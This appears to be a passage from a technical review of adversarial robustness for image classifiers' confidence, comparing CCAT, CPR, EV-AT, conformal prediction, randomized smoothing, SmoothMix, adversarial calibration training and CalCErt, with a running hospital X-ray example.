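| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

AT's loss favours a model that stays confident in the correct label when an image is altered, while CCAT's loss favours one whose confidence collapses. CCAT therefore penalises the stability that protects a correct answer from an underconfidence attack. An attacker who wants to flood the hospital's radiologists with cases only has to find one of the small changes for which CCAT has trained the model to give low confidence. UAT does the opposite, training the model to be highly confident on altered images that keep their label.

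Chen and colleagues found that CCAT rejected under 2 percent of clean MNIST test images, but for 99.3 percent of test images they found a change of at most 0.02 that made CCAT reject the image. That is about five steps of an 8-bit image, and one twentieth of the largest change allowed in that test.

The next table shows the percentage of images on which an attacker succeeds. The first column for each dataset includes images where the attacker gets a wrong label accepted or the model rejects the clean image. The second column also includes images that the model rejects after a change of up to 5 percent of the budget. The full budget is 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other datasets.

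| Defence | MNIST | MNIST, small rejections count | SVHN | SVHN, small rejections count | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, small rejections count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT with a threshold | 8.4 | 8.5 | 53.9 | 53.9 | 50.0 | 50.1 |
| TRADES with a threshold | 6.0 | 6.1 | 47.1 | 47.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| CCAT | 16.8 | 92.6 | 54.7 | 100 | 72.3 | 100 |
| AT with a consistency check | 3.9 | 3.9 | 44.2 | 44.2 | 43.3 | 43.3 |

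Counting rejections of slightly changed images as errors hardly affects the results for AT and TRADES, but it reduces CCAT's robustness to almost zero. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, these changes are smaller than half a step in 8-bit pixel values, so saving the image at 8 bits would round them away. CCAT is still vulnerable, because an attacker who can make larger changes can do at least as well.

Some of this conflict would remain with any training method. Suppose a system rejects every input in a band within a distance $w$ of the decision boundary. To get a wrong label accepted, an attacker has to move an image across the boundary and a further $w$ beyond it, so a budget of $\varepsilon$ exposes only images closer to the boundary than $\varepsilon - w$. To cause a rejection with a smaller budget $b$, the attacker only has to move an image into the band, which exposes every image closer than $b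 + w$. With $\varepsilon = 8$, $b = 4$ and $w = 2$, both limits are 6. Widening the band to $w = 4$ lowers the first limit to 4 and raises the second to 8. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this trade-off for two-class problems and show that no other rejection rule can do better in the worst case. A model can reduce both risks only if its images lie further from the boundary before the attack.

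The last row of the table shows consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), the defence Chen and colleagues propose. CPR does not change the confidence of an AT or TRADES model. For each input, it runs a short PGD search in a small neighbourhood and rejects the input if the search changes the label. Because the neighbourhood is small, tiny changes to an input rarely trigger a rejection. But with the full perturbation budget, an attacker could make CPR on a TRADES model fail on 99.6 percent of MNIST images, nearly always by getting them rejected. CPR also needs about ten extra forward and backward passes for every CIFAR-10 image it classifies.

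On Chen and colleagues' figures for SVHN and CIFAR-10, CCAT would expose a hospital to more referrals without reducing the number of confident errors. A hospital might accept the extra referrals if confident errors did fall, because a needless referral takes up a radiologist's time, while a confident "normal" on an infected patient's X-ray may leave the patient untreated.

### Evidence instead of probabilities

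EV-AT, the evidential method from *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, trains a model to have sensible confidence on clean images and then keep it stable under attack. It doesn't train the model to have low confidence on altered images.

The values $\alpha_k$, each class's evidence plus 1, are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Their sum, $S$, is called the strength. If an X-ray has evidence of 47 for "normal", 1 for "infection" and 0 for "mass", the parameters are 48, 2 and 1, the strength is 51, and "normal" has a probability of 48/51, or 0.94. With no evidence, every class has a probability of one third.

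The loss has three parts:

$$-\log\frac{\alpha_y}{S} \;+\; \lambda\,\text{KL}\big(\text{Dir}(\tilde{\alpha}) \,\|\, \text{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big) \;+\; \beta\, D\big(\log\alpha(x),\, \log\alpha(x+\delta^*)\big).$$

The first part is the cross-entropy of the predicted probabilities on the clean image. The second addresses raised confidence by penalising only evidence for wrong classes, since $\tilde{\alpha}$ sets the true class's evidence to zero. For an infected patient's X-ray, this penalty (before weighting by λ) is 0 if "normal" and "mass" have no evidence, 0.27 if "normal" has 1 unit and 2.45 if it has 10. The third part penalises the difference $D$ between the outputs for the clean image and the image altered by $\delta^*$, the change that makes this difference largest.

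Only the third part of the loss uses altered images, and it penalises both rises and falls in confidence. EV-AT therefore avoids CCAT's conflict in principle, as TRADES does. The paper also describes EV-AT as pushing adversarial inputs towards higher entropy, but no term in the loss rewards higher entropy on altered images.

The system rejects inputs by predictive entropy, which depends only on the probabilities, not on the strength of the evidence. Evidence of 0 for every class and evidence of 99 for every class give the same entropy, so the rejection rule doesn't separate ignorance from balanced evidence.

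### Selective prediction with EV-AT

The paper's main score is AUGRC, which is related to AURC. It is the share of all inputs that the system both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over coverages. If the error rate is $e$, uninformative confidence gives $e/2$ and a perfect ranking gives $e^2/2$. The table shows results in percent for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with basic augmentation, both on clean inputs and under AutoAttack at 8/255. The last column is $e^2/2$ for the error rate under attack. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) also perturbs the model's weights during training.

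| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | AUGRC, clean | AUGRC, attacked | Lowest possible AUGRC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 85.1 | 51.6 | 2.79 | 12.32 | 11.70 |
| TRADES | 84.5 | 52.9 | 3.83 | 12.82 | 11.08 |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.9 | 55.9 | 3.58 | 11.26 | 9.75 |
| EV-AT | 88.2 | 55.4 | 2.20 | 10.70 | 9.95 |

EV-AT has the lowest AUGRC in both conditions. Across four kinds of augmentation, its clean and attacked scores averaged 6.52, compared with 7.68 for TRADES-AWP and about 8.5 for TRADES.

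The last column helps separate ranking from accuracy. Under attack, EV-AT is 0.75 points above the lowest AUGRC possible at its accuracy, compared with 1.51 for TRADES-AWP and 1.74 for TRADES. EV-AT therefore ranks its errors better than either version of TRADES. But AT is only 0.62 above its minimum, so EV-AT's advantage over AT under attack comes from making fewer errors.

EV-AT also includes AWP and depends on it. With AugMix augmentation, removing AWP raised EV-AT's averaged AUGRC from 6.67 to 8.21, worse than plain AT's 7.93. The special search matters less, since AUGRC improved slightly, to 6.38, when EV-AT generated its training examples with AT's cross-entropy search instead.

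None of this tests EV-AT against an attack on confidence, because AutoAttack and the paper's PGD attacks all aim to change the label. AutoAttack is especially uninformative here, because its public code returns the original image whenever none of its attacks changes the label. The model's correct answers under AutoAttack therefore probably kept the confidence they had on the original images, which would explain why all four methods come so close to a perfect ranking. EV-AT already trains with a search that distorts the evidence, and running that search on the test images would be a natural next experiment. The benchmark also includes no images from unfamiliar classes.

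### Larger and smaller prediction sets

Conformal prediction also gives a measure of a model's uncertainty. It returns a set of labels for each image, and a larger set indicates more uncertainty. The sets are designed to contain the true label with a chosen frequency. The method uses a separate group of labelled images to set the cut-off for including a label, so the guarantee holds only if new images resemble that group.

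Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, tested this with a coverage target of 90 percent. For undefended models, a 100-step PGD attack at 8/255 made the prediction sets almost as large as the full list of classes. Without an attack, the sets averaged 1.03 labels on CIFAR-10 and 2.39 on CIFAR-100. Adversarially trained models returned much smaller sets under attack, as the table shows. Caltech-256 has 257 classes of objects, and CUB200 has 200 species of bird.

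| Average set size | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT, under PGD | 3.10 | 23.8 | 43.2 | 37.4 |
| TRADES, under PGD | 3.31 | 27.6 | 44.8 | 52.2 |
| AT, under AutoAttack | 2.54 | 14.3 | 23.7 | 17.8 |
| TRADES, under AutoAttack | 2.49 | 12.2 | 22.8 | 22.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that improved versions of adversarial training (AT) often enlarge the sets. TRADES produced larger sets than AT on all four datasets under PGD, although the gap on Caltech-256 is within the noise. Under AutoAttack, its sets were larger only on CUB200. MART, another variant, produced larger sets than AT on all four datasets under AutoAttack.

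Two proposed changes to training can be used separately or together. The first weights each altered image's loss by the rank of its true class. With 100 classes, the weight is 1 for an image whose true class ranks first, about 4.9 if it ranks third, and 1.4 if it ranks 51st. This concentrates training on images the model nearly gets right. On Caltech-256 under AutoAttack, the weighting reduced the average prediction set from adversarial training from 23.7 labels to 18.5.

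The second change adds 0.3 times the predictive entropy to the loss on altered images, which rewards confident predictions. On Caltech-256, it reduced TRADES' sets from 22.8 labels to 15.0, but clean accuracy fell from 69.6 to 57.2 percent.

The entropy term rewards confidence on altered images, which is the opposite of what CCAT does and could make overconfidence attacks worse. For example, if the first class is the true one and a prediction changes from (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) to (0.1, 0.9, 0), AT's loss stays the same. With the entropy term, the loss falls from 2.59 to 2.40, so training favours the more confident mistake. A smaller set of possible diagnoses is useful to a hospital only if it still contains the right one.

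Liu and colleagues set the cut-off on images altered by the same attack as the test images, so their tests can't reveal this danger. The sets keep their 90 percent coverage under any attack, and the only visible damage is that they get larger. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes the defender knows the attack. A hospital would more likely set the cut-off on clean images, and an attacker who raised confidence in wrong answers could then produce small sets that omit the true label.

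On CIFAR-100, a PGD attack that tried to lower confidence by maximising entropy gave AT prediction sets that averaged 23.8 labels, the same as under the attack on the label. Adding the entropy term to AT reduced the average to 21.8, so the extra confidence did not make the model more vulnerable to this attack.

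## Can a limit on confidence changes be guaranteed?

Researchers can prove a limit on how far an attacker can move a model's confidence, but so far only for small perturbation budgets and mostly for a modified version of the model. Adversarial training does not provide such a proof, and tests that rely on attacks can miss damage that a stronger attack would cause, as Chen and colleagues showed with a stronger search against CCAT.

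Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, ran four PGD attacks that raise or lower confidence without changing the label. They tested an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 2/255. The worst attack raised the ordinary model's calibration error from 3.7 to 47.2 percent, and the adversarially trained model's from 9.0 to 13.5 percent. This is strong evidence that adversarial training reduces the damage, but 13.5 percent is only the highest error that the four attacks produced. Each attack also stopped as soon as the label changed, and one that took smaller steps at that point might have done more damage.

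A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can move the confidence past a stated limit. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) note in *CalCErt* that computing a network's exact robustness is coNP-hard, which makes it impractical for large networks.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing avoids this computation by changing the model. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced the standard version in 2019. To classify an image, the smoothed model works like this:

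1. Make many copies of the image, and add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of each copy.
2. Run an ordinary network, called the base classifier, on every copy.
3. Combine the outputs, by a vote or an average.

If the model averages the probabilities, its output for class $k$ is

$$\bar{p}_k(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, \sigma^2 I)}\big[\,p_k(x+\eta)\,\big].$$

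The average changes slowly even if the base classifier is erratic, because noisy copies of a clean image and a slightly altered one come from overlapping distributions. If the attacker's change has an $L_2$ length of σ, the two distributions share about 62 percent of their probability, so an average of values between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 0.38 between the two images. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that the attacker also can't tailor the change to the noise, because the defender draws new noise for every query.

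### From a guaranteed label to guaranteed confidence

In Cohen and colleagues' version, each noisy copy counts as one vote for its predicted label. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, object that a copy labelled with 0.51 confidence then counts as much as one labelled with 0.99. If the base classifier labels 95 percent of an X-ray's copies "normal" with 0.51 confidence, the label has a strong guarantee even though the classifier is barely confident in it. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found little correlation between the size of the label guarantee and the model's confidence.

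They therefore average the probabilities and limit how far the average can move. Let $p$ be the smoothed model's probability for a class, $R$ the $L_2$ perturbation budget, and Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Their simpler bound is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right) \;\leq\; \bar{p}(x+\delta) \;\leq\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\right) \quad \text{whenever } \|\delta\|_2 \leq R.$$

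The lower limit comes from the worst case, in which the base classifier gives the class a probability of 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other, and the attacker moves straight towards the 0 side. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the average can't fall further for any other base classifier that starts with the same average.

Suppose the hospital smooths its classifier with σ = 0.25, and the smoothed confidence in "normal" for a healthy patient's X-ray is 0.94. For an attacker with $R = 0.25$, the calculation is:

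1. $\Phi^{-1}(0.94) = 1.55$, and $R/\sigma = 1$.
2. The floor is $\Phi(1.55 - 1) = \Phi(0.55) = 0.71$.
3. The ceiling is $\Phi(1.55 + 1) = \Phi(2.55) = 0.995$.

| Budget $R$ | Lowest possible confidence | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.995 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.9998 |

The floor stays above one half, which guarantees the label, up to $R = 0.39$. It stays above the hospital's threshold of 0.90 only up to $R = 0.07$, so the guarantee that the hospital will still file the image reaches less than a fifth as far. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a classifier that flags unsafe inputs, where a higher threshold gives a stricter guarantee that covers fewer inputs.

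The upper limit protects against overconfidence attacks, even when the model's answer is wrong, because it doesn't depend on the true label. If the smoothed model gives an infected patient's X-ray a confidence of 0.80 in "normal", no change with an $L_2$ length below 0.11 can raise that confidence to 0.90. Kumar and colleagues derived both limits but tested only the lower one.

Nobody can compute the exact average in practice, so Kumar and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies. They then subtract a margin of 0.006, which leaves a probability of at most 0.001 that the estimate is too high. With 1,000 copies, the margin would be 0.06, and the X-ray's guaranteed confidence would be below 0.90 even without an attack.

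Their second bound also uses the spread of the scores. In their extreme example, every noisy copy scores exactly 0.55, and no attack can then lower the average. If half of the X-ray's copies score 0.90 and half score 0.98, then with 100,000 copies and $R = 0.25$, the second bound gives a floor of 0.85, compared with 0.69 from the average alone. The guarantee that the hospital files the image then holds up to $R = 0.14$ instead of 0.06.

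### Slow predictions and small budgets

If one run of the base classifier takes a millisecond, 100,000 runs take 100 seconds per image. Emde and colleagues spent 3,200 of their roughly 5,000 GPU hours on smoothing. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to estimate the smoothed probabilities in a single run, then lowers the top probability as a safety margin before computing a guarantee. This saves time when a developer needs many guarantees for the same model.

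The budgets are also small. With σ = 0.25, Kumar and colleagues could not certify any ImageNet label beyond an $L_2$ distance of about 0.95, even when every noisy copy had the same label. A change of one 8-bit step to every value in a 224-by-224 colour image has an $L_2$ length of 1.52, and nobody would notice it. More noise would extend the guarantee, but it also hides more of the image.

This noise lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, *SmoothMix* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2021) reports a clean accuracy of 76.6 percent for a smoothed ResNet-110 with σ = 0.25 and 65.7 percent with σ = 0.50. The undefended VGG16 that Galil and El-Yaniv attacked reached 93.5 percent. Both smoothed models used base classifiers trained on noisy images. Without that training, certified accuracy falls sharply, according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026).

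*Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, explains that the guarantee covers only the smoothed model. If the hospital certifies an X-ray with the smoothed model but uses the base classifier's confidence to decide whether to file it, the certificate doesn't apply to that decision.

### Moderating a smoothed model's confidence

Jeong and colleagues found that smoothed models can be more confident about altered images than about clean ones. With σ = 0.50, their CIFAR-10 model gave the true class an average of 66 percent of the votes on clean images. On images that an attacker had changed by an $L_2$ distance of 5, a wrong class received an average of 82 percent. They argue that these overconfident regions lie close to the clean images and reduce the distance over which the correct label holds.

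SmoothMix trains the model to be less confident in those regions:

1. Starting from a clean image, take a few large gradient steps that raise the smoothed model's loss on the true label. No fixed budget limits the result.
2. Draw a random λ between 0 and 0.5, and blend the two images, with a share of λ from the altered one.
3. Blend the targets in the same proportions, using the model's own smoothed prediction for the clean image and an even split over the classes for the altered one.
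4. Add the cross-entropy on the blended image to the ordinary loss on noisy images.

If the smoothed prediction for an X-ray is 0.94 "normal", the target at λ = 0.5 is 0.64. CCAT's target also moves towards an even split, but within the attack budget, while SmoothMix uses much more distant images.

The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images whose predicted label is correct and guaranteed by the certificate up to each distance, for σ = 0.50. SmoothAdv, by Salman and colleagues, is adversarial training applied to a smoothed model.

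| Training | No attack | $R = 0.5$ | $R = 1.0$ | $R = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 65.7 | 42.8 | 22.0 | 8.3 |
| SmoothAdv | 65.3 | 49.9 | 33.7 | 19.5 |
| SmoothMix | 65.0 | 49.2 | 34.5 | 23.5 |
| SmoothMix with one-step adversarial examples | 61.8 | 49.5 | 37.2 | 25.7 |

SmoothMix helps most at large distances, but that result covers only labels, not confidence. To certify a label up to $R = 1.0$ with this much noise, the label must receive at least 97.7 percent of the votes, so a larger guarantee for labels requires higher confidence on clean images, which may not be justified. Among the smoothed models that Emde and colleagues tested, those that kept more labels at large distances tended to have worse certified calibration.

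### The worst calibration error over a dataset

Kumar and colleagues warn that their guarantee doesn't make confidence accurate. A model that is wrong half the time could have a guaranteed confidence of 0.90 on every image. Emde and colleagues therefore use the confidence limits for individual images to bound the calibration of a whole dataset under attack.

The first measure is the top-label Brier score, the average squared difference between each confidence and its correctness (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The score is highest when confidence is at its lower limit for every right answer and at its upper limit for every wrong one. For the correctly labelled X-ray, a fall in confidence from 0.94 to 0.71 raises the squared difference from 0.004 to 0.084. Once the limits are known, the formula gives the highest possible score exactly.

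Lowering confidence in right answers and raising it in wrong ones doesn't always maximise ECE, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Suppose one right and one wrong answer are in the same bin, and the attacker can set each confidence anywhere between 0.72 and 0.78. Lowering the right answer to 0.72 and raising the wrong one to 0.78 gives an ECE of 0.25, while raising both to 0.78 gives 0.28.

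An attacker can also push a confidence into a neighbouring bin, so finding the worst ECE means choosing a bin and a confidence for every image at once. Emde and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with both yes-or-no and continuous variables, and solve it approximately. If the solver misses a worse combination, the reported error is too low. To reduce this risk, they run the solver with 16 settings and keep the highest result. This result, which they call the approximate certified calibration error (ACCE), is an estimate of the worst case rather than a proven limit.

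Both measures leave out images whose label the certificate can't guarantee at the chosen budget, so a low certified error gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack.

### Training against calibration attacks

Emde and colleagues' adversarial calibration training (ACT) searches for the altered images that most increase a calibration loss, and then trains the smoothed model to give those images their true labels:

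$$\min_\theta \; -\log \bar{p}_{y_n}(x_n + \delta_n^*; \theta), \qquad \delta^* = \underset{\|\delta_n\|_2 \leq \varepsilon}{\arg\max} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{calibration}}\big(\text{all altered images in the batch}\big).$$

Brier-ACT uses the Brier score as the calibration loss, and ACCE-ACT uses the ACCE. The ACCE depends on how the whole batch falls into bins, so ACCE-ACT trains on batches of 2,048 images instead of 256.

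They applied both versions to models already trained with SmoothAdv, for ten more passes through the data. The table gives the lowest ACCE (%) on CIFAR-10 among models whose certified accuracy was close to the highest. The third column is a control in which the extra training used SmoothAdv again.

| Budget $R$ | SmoothAdv | More SmoothAdv | Brier-ACT | ACCE-ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
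| 0.20 | 27.8 | 27.2 | 27.1 | 27.2 |
| 0.50 | 49.3 | 42.7 | 41.3 | 42.2 |
| 1.00 | 56.4 | 51.7 | 52.1 | 47.1 |

Most of the improvement up to $R = 0.50$ comes from extra training, not from the new objective. Only ACCE-ACT at $R = 1.00$ clearly beats the control, and the control achieves half of that gain. The models in that row have a certified accuracy of only 35 to 38 percent. A worst-case calibration error of 47 percent is also too high for the hospital to rely on a confidence threshold.

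ACCE-ACT also lowered the ACCE at $R = 1.00$ on SVHN (from 60.2 to 49.7 percent) and CIFAR-100 (from 60.5 to 53.1), but those comparisons lack the control. On ImageNet, the gains were only one or two points.

### Bounds without smoothing

CalCErt bounds the calibration error of an existing model without smoothing or retraining it. For each confidence bin, it adds three terms: the gap between accuracy and mean confidence on clean images, a margin that depends on the number of images in the bin, and $R$ times the steepest slope of the confidence at those images. For example, with a clean gap of 0.05, a margin of 0.10 for 200 images, a slope of 2 and $R = 0.1$, the bound is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.35.

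Fillioux and colleagues tested CalCErt on 11 medical image tasks with $R = 0.1$, using random noise and standard misclassification attacks. With vision transformers, the bound held in 90 to 99 percent of bins when the test images resembled the training images. With a ResNet-18 on images that differed from the training set, it held in only 23 to 57 percent. The bounds were also loose, averaging 0.32 to 0.50 away from the measured gap for the two smaller transformers.

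CalCErt's bound can fail because it is based only on the slope at the clean image, and confidence may change faster elsewhere within the budget. An attack aimed at confidence might therefore violate the bound more often than the attacks in the test did.

This estimate is unnecessary for a network whose design limits how fast its output can change. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses such networks to bound how far an attack can reduce the share of prediction sets that contain the true label. The bound holds for every perturbation budget at once, and it limits a loss that Liu and colleagues' tests could not reveal.
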